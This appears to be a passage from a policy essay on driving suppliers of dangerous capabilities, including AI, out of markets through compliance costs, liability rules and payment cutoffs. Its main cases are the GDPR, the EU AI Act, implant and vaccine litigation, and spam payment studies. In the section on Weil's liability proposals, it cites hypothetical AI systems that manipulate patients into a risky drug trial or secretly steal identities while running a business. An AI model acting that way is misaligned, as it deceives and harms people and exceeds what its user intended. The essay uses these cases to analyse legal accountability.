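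Repeating a design saves money only if the builder can build it the same way each time. American nuclear builders often had to change their plans during construction to meet new requirements, and two plants with the same reactor could differ in many other ways. This suggests that rules that keep changing can cost more than strict rules that stay the same. A government that wanted suppliers to quit could keep changing its rules, but this would also raise costs for suppliers whose products were safe.

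### Apps lost after a European privacy law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a rough idea of how many harmless products a general rule can remove. Since May 2018, it has required companies to protect personal data and, in many cases, to get consent before using it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For an app developer, complying means legal advice, paperwork and often less income from targeted advertising.

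Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, checked the Google Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019 and recorded 4.1 million apps. They counted an app as gone when it stopped appearing. To avoid undercounting recent apps, they compared groups of new apps that had had the same amount of time to turn up in their searches.

| Measure | Change around or after the GDPR |
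|---|---|
| Apps available in the store | About a third fewer |
| New apps | 47.2 percent fewer |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | 43.7 percent fewer |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | 40.0 percent fewer |
| Use of new apps, relative to the number of Android users | 45.3 percent lower |

The apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of all use, so few people would have missed them. The missing new apps mattered more because developers cannot predict well which apps will succeed, so the rule prevented future successes almost as often as future failures. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run users would lose about 32 percent of the value they got from apps.

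The GDPR removed riskier apps at a higher rate. Within one quarter, 29.7 percent of apps that asked for privacy-sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, had disappeared, compared with 15.6 percent of the others. But about half of all apps asked for no such permission, and they made up roughly a third of those that left. Some of these would have left anyway. More than two-thirds of the apps that asked for sensitive permissions were still available.

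The size of the effect is disputed. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, argued that the study mostly measured a purge of outdated and low-quality apps that Google had begun. Their full response, on a University of Oxford (2022) website, shows that Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day more than a month before the law took effect, and that Apple's store had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies but thought the changes came too early or too late to explain the exits. They had no unaffected group of apps to compare with, since developers in Israel, India and four other places outside the EU withdrew their apps about as often as European developers did. That pattern could mean that the law had worldwide effects, or that Google was removing apps everywhere.

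The fall in new apps is better supported, because it also happened in Apple's store, where the number of new apps per quarter had halved by late 2018. The fall began before the GDPR took effect, which is consistent with developers anticipating the law, although other causes could have produced the same pattern. The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers, all still in business. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch a finished app.

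The gain in privacy was small. About 50 percent of new apps asked for sensitive permissions before the GDPR and 44 percent afterward, and part of that decline continued an older trend. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found little change in how many let outside companies track their users. A general compliance cost can evidently remove many small suppliers without doing much about the harmful practice.

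### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets conditions on AI systems that lawmakers consider high-risk. One group is stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The other is AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

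Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law as it now stands. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must:

- identify the system's risks and reduce them, and keep doing so while the system is in use;
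- check that the training and test data are suitable and look for bias;
- write technical documentation and instructions for customers;
- make the system keep automatic logs and let a person oversee it;
- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system across the company.

The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. Most providers of stand-alone systems can do the assessment themselves. Lawmakers limited the role of outside assessors partly because few had enough experience with AI. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration, adds the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, and usually registers a stand-alone system in an EU database. After the sale, it has to monitor the system and report serious incidents.

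The best-known estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act are up to €400,000 for a system and up to 17 percent of its development cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) repeats both, but the sources it cites are weak evidence for them. For the €400,000, it cites a 2024 paper on AI practitioners' views of the law and the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which predates the AI Act by seven years. The 17 percent comes from a 2021 paper by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels research institute, written when the law was still a proposal. Neither figure can measure what companies spent, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply.

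The two estimates are equal for a system that costs about €2.4 million to develop, because 17 percent of that is €400,000, but they differ for cheaper systems. For one that costs €100,000, the percentage gives €17,000, which a small company might manage, while the fixed sum is four times the cost of building the system. Both are upper limits, and neither is enough to predict how many providers would quit, because that depends on how much profit their systems earn.

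Some providers may change how the law classifies their product instead of paying or quitting. Yew and colleagues describe ways to do this while obeying the letter of the law. A company might add a person who approves the system's output, then argue that the product only gives advice and is not an AI system under the AI Act. This may not make the product safer, because people tend to rely too much on advice from AI. Seed producers did something similar when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops. They used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that the rules did not cover. Yew and colleagues found little evidence so far of companies avoiding the Act this way.

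### Two postponements

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to fixed new dates, and the amendment entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the law firm Garrigues also reports. The amendment postponed only part of the Act, and it added to a separate list of banned practices.

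The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that lawmakers acted because delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The technical standards that would help companies show compliance were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise them. A provider that does not know which tests will count has to guess, and may have to redo the work, as American reactor builders did.

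Nobody yet knows how many providers the high-risk duties will drive out, because no provider has had to meet them. The delay shows one weakness of using compliance costs to suppress a capability. Once lawmakers have postponed a cost, a supplier may decide to wait, especially if its industry can persuade them to postpone it again.

### Do compliance costs protect large companies?

Critics often argue that compliance costs help the biggest suppliers, because fixed costs are a smaller share of their revenue. Evidence from the app market partly supports this argument. The apps that disappeared had few users, and Kollnig and colleagues found that a few large companies still dominated tracking after the GDPR. If those companies cause most of the harm, a rule that removes their smaller competitors may strengthen them without helping the public.

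Size does not always help, though. American electricity companies were large, but each new plant brought its own inspections, redesign and delays, so they could not spread the cost across plants. Large firms can absorb a single company-wide audit more easily than conditions that apply separately to each plant, customer or use.

Concentration can be useful if the aim is to limit who supplies a dangerous capability. Inspectors can watch five large companies more easily than five hundred small ones, and a large company has more to lose if it breaks the rules. But the remaining companies may get better at meeting the conditions. South Korea's single utility built reactors at falling cost, and an AI company that has taken several systems through the process will probably find the next one easier. A cost that was high enough to deter suppliers at first may have little effect a few years later.

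Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small firms, and the 2026 amendment extends some of the AI Act's existing relief to companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. This makes sense for preserving competition, but it works against suppressing a dangerous capability, because a company with ten employees can sell software as harmful as a large company's. Relief based on how little harm a product can do would avoid this problem, but officials would have to assess each product.

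### When approval helps a product sell

A company that has met the conditions can advertise this, which may persuade cautious customers to buy a product they would otherwise have avoided. The first section's vendor earned a profit of $40 million a year before compliance cost it $15 million. If its running costs grow in line with sales, compliance increases its profit once approval raises sales by more than 37.5 percent. If serving extra customers costs almost nothing, as is common in software, the threshold is 15 percent.

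Approval may also lead people to believe claims that the regulator hasn't checked. Korzekwa suspects that the public and policymakers cannot always tell a regulator's position from the scientific consensus. A CE mark on a high-risk AI system may look like an outside expert's judgment, even when the provider assessed the system itself.

Whether extra sales are a problem depends on what the conditions require. If they remove the danger, more sales of the approved product are a success, just as reformers in 1912 would have been glad to see more safe matches sold. If they only require paperwork, the product stays dangerous and gains a better reputation. Some conditions could even make a product more dangerous. A face recognition system that passes an accuracy test is less likely to misidentify people, but it is also more useful for tracking political opponents. When a product causes harm by working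 well, testing whether it works is a poor way to discourage it, unless the tests cost more than any supplier can earn.

Approval does not guarantee a good reputation. Three Mile Island had an operating license when its reactor melted down, and the accident hurt the whole American nuclear industry. Regulators can also make approval less useful as advertising by approving a system only for a named purpose and requiring the supplier to state what nobody has tested.

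If a product harms someone, that person may use the supplier's compliance records, such as test results and incident reports, to prove that the supplier knew of the danger. The supplier may cite its approval as evidence that it took reasonable care.

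## Liability: when the risk of being sued drives suppliers out

Under negligence, a supplier pays for the harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, according to Harvard economist Steven Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

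### Paying for the choice of activity

Strict liability and negligence can both make a firm careful. Under strict liability, the firm gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence, it owes nothing if it takes the care that courts expect. When accidents happen despite that care, the firm pays for them only under strict liability.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, used motorists as an example. Even careful motorists occasionally hit pedestrians. Under negligence they owe nothing for these accidents, so the danger to pedestrians gives them no reason to drive less. Under strict liability they pay for every such accident, so they will make a trip only if it is worth more than the risk it creates. Taxi drivers would pass the cost on to passengers, and higher fares would mean fewer rides.

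The same reasoning applies to the company in the second section that identifies strangers from photographs, where each search costs the company 50 cents and does $3 of harm on average. Suppose that $3 of harm remains after the company has taken every precaution a court would think reasonable. Under negligence it owes nothing and can keep selling searches for little more than 50 cents. Under strict liability it owes $3 a search on average, which affects its price as a $3 tax would. Strict liability also spares officials from estimating the harm in advance, because courts measure it afterward, one case at a time.

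The charge reaches the full $3 only if every victim sues, and most would never learn of the search. Lawmakers can make suing more worthwhile by setting fixed damages for each violation, as Illinois did for biometric data such as face scans. A large company can also sue on its own behalf, as WhatsApp did against the spyware maker NSO Group.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits with safety rules on four considerations: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that lawsuits suit ordinary accidents, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

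Strict liability matters most when the victims are strangers to the seller. Restaurant customers who know the risk of food poisoning will weigh it along with the price of a meal, and will go elsewhere if the risk is too high. A woman whose photograph someone else uploads to an image generator is not a customer, so she cannot influence the seller this way.

American courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against the requirement that the activity be uncommon, which could exclude widely used AI products even if a court thought them dangerous.

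### Firms with little to lose

Damages deter a firm only up to the value of what it owns. A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electric company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only $100 million.

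The first section's vendor left the market when compliance, liability and closed markets together cost it $42 million a year. Suppose it has a small rival with $20 million in sales, $12 million in running costs and $5 million in assets. The rival ignores the compliance rules and faces the same 10 percent yearly chance of a $150 million judgment, but it can lose only its $5 million in assets.

| | Careful vendor | Small rival |
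|---|---|---|
| Profit before any measure | $40m | $8m |
| Compliance | $15m | $0 |
| Expected liability | $15m | $0.5m |
| Closed markets | $12m | $2.4m |
| Profit left | −$2m | $5.1m |

The rival keeps $5.1 million a year while the careful vendor leaves, and the rival can then compete for the vendor's customers. Fully enforcing either compliance or liability would drive the rival out too, because $15 million in compliance costs or expected liability is more than it earns. The vendor has $13 million left after compliance costs and closed markets, so a 10 percent chance of losing everything drives it out only if it has more than $130 million to lose.

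A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costing $400,000 a year would halve the chance of a judgment, preventing $7.5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the rival only $250,000, which is 5 percent of its assets, so the rival does without it. Under negligence, the safeguard removes the rival's whole expected liability of $500,000 if courts accept it as reasonable care, so the rival buys it. In Shavell's model, too, a shortage of assets generally reduces care more under strict liability than under negligence. A government that chooses strict liability to discourage a dangerous activity may therefore get less care from the poorest firms that continue it.

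### Insurance

Governments can reach such firms by requiring them to carry liability insurance. An insurer that expected to pay $150 million one year in ten would charge the rival about $15 million a year, and the rival would have to leave the market.

This works well only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. The insurer can check whether a power plant has installed a safety device, for example, but may not be able to tell how well the owner trains the operators. If care does not affect the premium, a fully insured firm has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one that could lose its own money. The Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently for this reason.

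A government could instead require suppliers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that asset and insurance requirements can both shut out poorer firms whose activity is worthwhile. His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily pay the $100,000, though a government that wants fewer suppliers may accept this.

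Insurance and asset rules are hard to apply to a seller in another country. The 1986 article discusses making parent companies or shareholders pay, which helps if they have money and can control the firm. It also discusses criminal penalties, which can deter people who have no money.

Compulsory insurance also works only if insurers are willing to sell it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that in the 1980s makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment, along with day care centers and town governments, could not afford or obtain insurance because insurers could not predict what courts would do. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. If every insurer refused to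 cover some AI capability, a law requiring insurance for it would amount to a ban decided by insurers.

### Suppliers of materials for medical implants

A wealthy firm may leave a market even if it expects to win every case. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what followed the 1990 bankruptcy of Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Some of Vitek's implants had broken apart inside patients. Since Vitek could not pay, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants.

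DuPont faced 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states over implants that contained its material. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant contained five cents' worth of the material, and DuPont's total revenue from them was a few thousand dollars.

Around the same time, patients with silicone breast implants sued the companies that had supplied the silicone. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Leaving was easy, since polymer sales for implants brought in about 0.005 percent as much revenue as polymer sales for other uses.

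To measure the effect on new devices, Galasso and Luo counted U.S. medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They searched the patents' text to separate implants from other devices and left out jaw and breast implants because those products had failed. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other medical devices.

Several checks support the conclusion that the loss of suppliers caused much of this fall. The two groups of patents had followed similar trends before 1990. American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. New implants also became less common in government approval data. The polymer makers' own inventing did not decline.

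In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices had cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not deduct any benefit of fewer defective implants.

Lawsuits against the device makers themselves had a milder effect. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. Mass lawsuits typically lasted about seven years, and during that time the company being sued introduced about 40 percent fewer new products of the kind involved. The rate at which it introduced other products was unaffected, and the reduced rate recovered soon after the litigation ended. Products introduced after the litigation had fewer and less severe reports of harm than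 earlier ones.

A company that depends on a product for its income has good reason to keep selling it and make it safer, whereas DuPont had almost nothing to gain by staying in the market. Liability therefore seems most likely to drive out firms for which the dangerous market is a sideline, and those firms may also supply many harmless products.

### Childhood vaccines before 1986

In the early 1980s, many parents sued American makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, because they blamed it for permanent disabilities. The claims in 1984 came to $1.3 billion, more than 20 times the value of that year's sales, according to Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). Several companies stopped making the vaccine because they feared the legal costs, even of cases they would win.

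In 1986 Congress created a program that compensates families for vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault, and funded it with a tax on each dose. Lederle, one of the manufacturers that stayed in the market, charged $11.40 a dose that year. According to the Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication, Lederle later told a meeting that it had cut its price four times, to $5.41, because of the program and the fall in lawsuits. The tax added $4.56, for a total of $9.97. Manufacturers still paid something toward the harm, but they now knew the amount in advance.

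Lederle had an interest in keeping the program, so its explanation alone is not strong evidence. Lawsuits were also not the only reason companies left. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, found that exits from American vaccine markets fit a different explanation, in which makers with high fixed costs compete on price and quality until only one or a few remain. Liability probably sped up the departures in the 1980s, but it is unclear how many it caused.

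### AI companies in court

Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters, has given up some customers under legal pressure. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to go forward in May 2025, and other families also sued. That October the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

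Besides the lawsuits, the company faced questions from regulators, and two senators had just proposed banning companion chatbots for minors. The company said minors made up less than 10 percent of its users, so, like DuPont, it could give up a small part of its business that carried much of its legal risk. Teenagers could still lie about their age or turn to another chatbot.

OpenAI is in a different position, because ChatGPT is central to its business. In August 2026 it faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. If device makers are a guide, these suits are more likely to make OpenAI change ChatGPT than withdraw it.

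Plaintiffs in such cases may have trouble showing why a model behaved as it did, but the law professor Anat Lior told Axios that they will not always need to. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that fact alone.

### The European Union's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its role in the harm when either is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or certain other businesses in the supply chain, which makes moving abroad a less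 effective way to avoid liability.

The directive is weaker than strict liability in Shavell's sense, because a company owes nothing for harm done by a product without a defect. An accurate face search that helps a stalker find someone may have worked as designed. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but privacy violations and discrimination alone are not grounds for a claim. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. These limits exclude much of the harm from the capabilities that governments most want to discourage.

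### Strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to go further and treat the development of the most advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. His 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that negligence is too lenient a standard for developers. If a motorist in a large SUV runs someone over, a court will consider whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Similarly, a court would probably consider only whether an AI developer had carried out the usual tests, even if its engineers knew that users could get around the safeguards.

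Following the usual practice may not prevent harm when nobody knows how to make a system reliably safe. Weil thinks a developer that had to pay for all the harm its system caused would sometimes delay a release until better safeguards existed. He expects useful products to stay on the market, because their benefits would exceed the damages their makers had to pay.

Some disasters are too large for ordinary damages to deter, so Weil proposes punitive damages, which are money awarded beyond the victim's loss. When a system does a small harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would make the developer pay for the larger risk too. His example is an AI system that manipulates patients into joining a dangerous drug trial because it cannot recruit enough of them honestly.

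The method depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, and a court could collect at most $10 billion from the developer and its insurers. If there were 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, adding $5 billion to the damages for each near miss would charge the full $5 trillion. If there were only ten, the court would have to add $500 billion each time, which is 50 times what it could collect. Weil accepts that punitive damages would then fail, and that a government might have to approve systems before release instead. Courts would also need to estimate the size of the risk, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

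He concedes that liability has other limits. Nobody would have a right to sue over election interference. A company that publishes its model's parameters may push competitors to rush and take less care, but people harmed by the competitors' products could not realistically sue that company. Developers might move abroad, and governments that build AI are mostly immune from lawsuits.

*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) defends a narrower Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design. Suppose a user asks an AI system to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities. The user could not have foreseen this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the same conduct by a person would have been a civil wrong, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the system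 intended it or could have foreseen it.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. He thinks negligence liability can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. Lawmakers could keep the negligence rule but make the developer prove that it took care, which would help victims who cannot see what happened inside the company.

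Ball mainly objects to holding developers liable when users deliberately do harm. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and he compares it to electricity and the telephone network, whose operators are not liable for crimes that customers commit with them. He also expects lawyers to sue whoever has the most money. For example, the Chinese AI agent Manus used a model from the American developer Anthropic, and Ball thinks Anthropic would be the easiest target if a customer misused the agent.

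DuPont's experience supports him on this point. But a developer has more control over misuse of its model than a telephone company has over fraud committed by telephone, because the developer chooses what the model can do and can often train it to refuse. The comparison is even weaker for a product with one main use, such as an app for making fake nude photographs.

Ben Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that if one leading developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the others should cover the rest, with the riskiest paying the most. Friedman expects this to make competitors watch one another and share safety tools. It could encourage them to agree on limits before a race begins. Once a race is under way, though, a firm that must help pay for its rival's disaster gains less by holding back, much as in Tan's model of two rivals facing the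 same loss.

### Proposals to protect developers

Congress has often shielded industries it wanted to keep. Besides the vaccine and implant laws, it capped the liability of nuclear plants in 1957 and protected gun makers in 2005 from lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Congress may therefore shield the makers of a widely valued product once they begin to leave the market. Makers of a tool with few respectable customers would find it harder to get such help.

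American lawmakers have not settled whether AI companies should face more liability or less. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which relied on negligence to hold the largest developers responsible for disasters, but the governor vetoed it. By August 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a children's online safety bill, the KIDS Act, without a duty of care, while a Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that keep minors online longer.

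Under Ball's proposal, developers could volunteer for yearly audits by private organizations licensed by a government commission. In return, a developer that met an organization's safety standards would receive a safe harbor, meaning protection from civil suits over harm caused by its users' misuse. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If the commission withdrew an organization's license for lax oversight, every developer that organization had certified would also lose protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient auditor.

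A safe harbor works against a government that wants suppliers to leave. Suppose that all of the liability of the vendor in the first section comes from misuse, and that its $15 million of compliance spending also earns it certification. The vendor no longer expects to pay $15 million in damages, so it makes $13 million a year instead of losing $2 million, and it stays. The small rival would not join the safe harbor, because protection from lawsuits is worth only $500,000 a year to a firm with $5 million to lose.

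## Market access: cutting a supplier off from buyers, money and platforms

A seller with few assets has little to lose in a lawsuit, but it still needs customers and a way to collect their money. Suing the small rival in the previous section would require finding it and having a court hear the case, but a payment company could stop most of the rival's income by closing its account.

### Where a supplier can lose access

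Governments and companies control several points that a supplier has to pass through to reach its buyers or its money.

| Point of control | Who decides | What the supplier can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | Public agencies that buy the product | Sell to private customers or other governments |
| Foreign markets | Governments that license exports or set conditions on imports | Sell at home, or move |
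| Investment and loans | Banks, pension funds and fund managers | Find other investors, or a state owner |
| Card payments | Card networks and their member banks | Take bank transfers, cash or cryptocurrency |
| App stores | Mainly Apple and Google | Sell through a website |
| Cloud hosting | Companies that rent out computers | Rent from another host, or buy machines |

Governments cut off some kinds of access by law, as the United States does when it puts a foreign spyware firm on its Entity List and restricts exports to it. Companies cut off others voluntarily, as Apple and Google do when they remove apps that make fake nude images.

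Being refused service hurts a supplier most when a few intermediaries serve many suppliers and replacing one takes a long time. Suppose an online shop takes $10,000 a day. If it loses its web address and registers another within ten minutes, it misses about $70 of sales, but if it loses its bank and needs three weeks to find a new one, it misses $210,000. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for 90 to 180 days, so the old bank may also be holding $90,000 to $180,000 of the shop's money.

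### Tracing the money behind spam

The best evidence on this comes from spam email. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed spam from the message to the bank that took the customer's money. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web links from anti-spam organizations and from captive copies of spam-sending programs. Their software visited web domains that accounted for 98 percent of the links. They then identified the sites that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or counterfeit software.

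Those sites used 69,002 domains but belonged to only 45 affiliate programs or store brands. An affiliate program runs the shop, takes the payments, arranges the shipping, and pays spammers a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent, on each sale they bring in.

The researchers next tried to buy something from each major program. They attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 got far enough for the card issuer to tell them which bank was collecting the money. They found only 13 banks, three of which handled payments for the goods advertised in over 95 percent of the spam.

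Domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, were concentrated too. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But a spammer could replace an address far more easily than they could replace a bank.

| What a spam seller needs | Who supplies it | Cost and time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1, within minutes |
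| Hosting | Thousands of companies, and millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month, on demand |
| Account for card payments | Few banks willing to take the risk | Days or weeks, plus fees and money held back |

The team kept ordering for four more months. Many programs changed banks in that time, but only one bank was new to the researchers. They proposed listing these banks and having American banks refuse card payments to them for the kinds of goods involved. A few test purchases would update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts.

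In 2011 this was still a prediction. The team had not yet seen anyone close these accounts systematically. It also assumed that all the shops in a program used the same bank, and its purchases supported that assumption with two exceptions.

### When card networks acted on complaints

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and raised its fines. Card networks had also agreed with brand owners on a complaint process, in which a brand owner buys a counterfeit from a website and sends the evidence to the card network. The network identifies the seller's bank and tells it to deal with the account or face fines. A bank that keeps offending can lose its right to open merchant accounts.

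*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a study by some of the same researchers, followed 25 pharmacy programs and 15 counterfeit software programs for two years. The researchers attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also learned the dates of roughly 170 complaints against the accounts of more than 25 programs. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

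Accounts also fall out of use for other reasons, so the researchers compared 48 lost accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not. For each account, they checked what happened when they next ordered from the same program.

| Next order from the same program | After an account with no complaint | After an account with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
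| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly pushed sellers out of their banks. The table gives much weaker evidence that they pushed sellers out of business, since orders stopped succeeding almost as often without a complaint. Among software programs, no further order succeeded after 38 percent of the accounts with complaints (only six of 16), compared with 18 percent of the others. Among pharmacies, the figure was lower with a complaint than without one. Some sellers may also have refused orders because they recognized the researchers.

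The sellers' messages to one another are better evidence of exit. From November 2011, one large software maker complained about every program that sold copies of its products and every new account those programs opened. The operators of one program, OEMPay, told their affiliates that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era." OEM was the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later, someone wrote that all the software programs had closed.

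Two had survived by removing the complaining company's products from their shops and continuing to sell other companies' software. Only a brand's owner could complain about copies of it, and the other owners had not complained.

Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and that trade was larger and more profitable. The sellers there found ways to hide:

- Fourteen programs telephoned customers to confirm orders, which made undercover purchases harder.
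- Some asked for a photo of the customer's identity card. One affiliate said that only about 10 percent of orders then went through.
- Many disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. At the start of the study about 10 percent of pharmacy payments carried a false category, and in its last two months close to 70 percent did.
- Some replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions, so that the brand owner had less to complain about.

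Each of these measures lost the sellers money or customers. A seller who lost a bank could also lose more than $1 million in withheld revenue, while a test purchase cost those trying to shut sellers down a few tens of dollars. McCoy and colleagues concluded that occasional closures raise sellers' costs, but that sellers quit only when someone pursues every program and every new account.

In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) found that undermining payments to services that knock websites offline for a fee can limit what those services do. Google (2015) made fake Google accounts 30 to 40 percent more expensive on the black market by targeting the supplies that sellers need to register them in bulk.

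Losing card payments hurts a supplier this much only when its buyers are ordinary consumers. Counterfeit software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin after losing their card accounts, apparently without success, because customers who could not pay by card went elsewhere. A buyer who badly wants something that few others sell will go to more trouble to pay, and cryptocurrency is easier to use now than it was in 2012. Blocking payments also does nothing to stop an AI tool that is given away.

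### Cluster munitions and the last American producer

Arms makers sell to governments, so other points of control matter more to them. A cluster munition is a bomb or shell that scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these don't explode on landing and can kill people who find them years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a treaty adopted in 2008, forbids its members to use, make, transfer or stockpile the weapons. The United States never joined, so American companies could legally keep making them.

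Textron was the last American company to make cluster munitions. The US government last set aside money for new ones in 2007, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, and after that American factories made them only for foreign orders. Those orders let Textron survive the loss of US government purchases, but each foreign sale needed approval from the president's administration and Congress.

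In May 2016 the White House quietly suspended transfers of Textron's weapon to Saudi Arabia, which had used it in Yemen. In June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against making the suspension law (Human Rights Watch, 2016). On August 30 Textron's board ended production. In its *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice to investors, the company cited reduced orders and a political environment that made approvals hard to get.

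The campaign Stop Explosive Investments argued in *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* that investors had probably influenced the company's decision too, because many in Europe had excluded it. In 2007 Belgium had become the first country to ban investment in producers of cluster munitions, according to the Dutch peace organization PAX (2018), and by 2018 eleven countries had such laws. But the campaign also counted 49 financial institutions that still had about $12.4 billion invested in Textron. Textron did not mention investors in its notice, and a shortage of customers is enough to explain why it stopped.

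Figures on total investment can mislead in the same way. Between 2017 and 2018, the money that PAX counted as invested in cluster munition producers fell from $31 billion to $9 billion. Stop Explosive Investments acknowledged that part of the fall came from Textron and one of its suppliers leaving the business. PAX stopped counting their investors, whether or not they had sold any shares.

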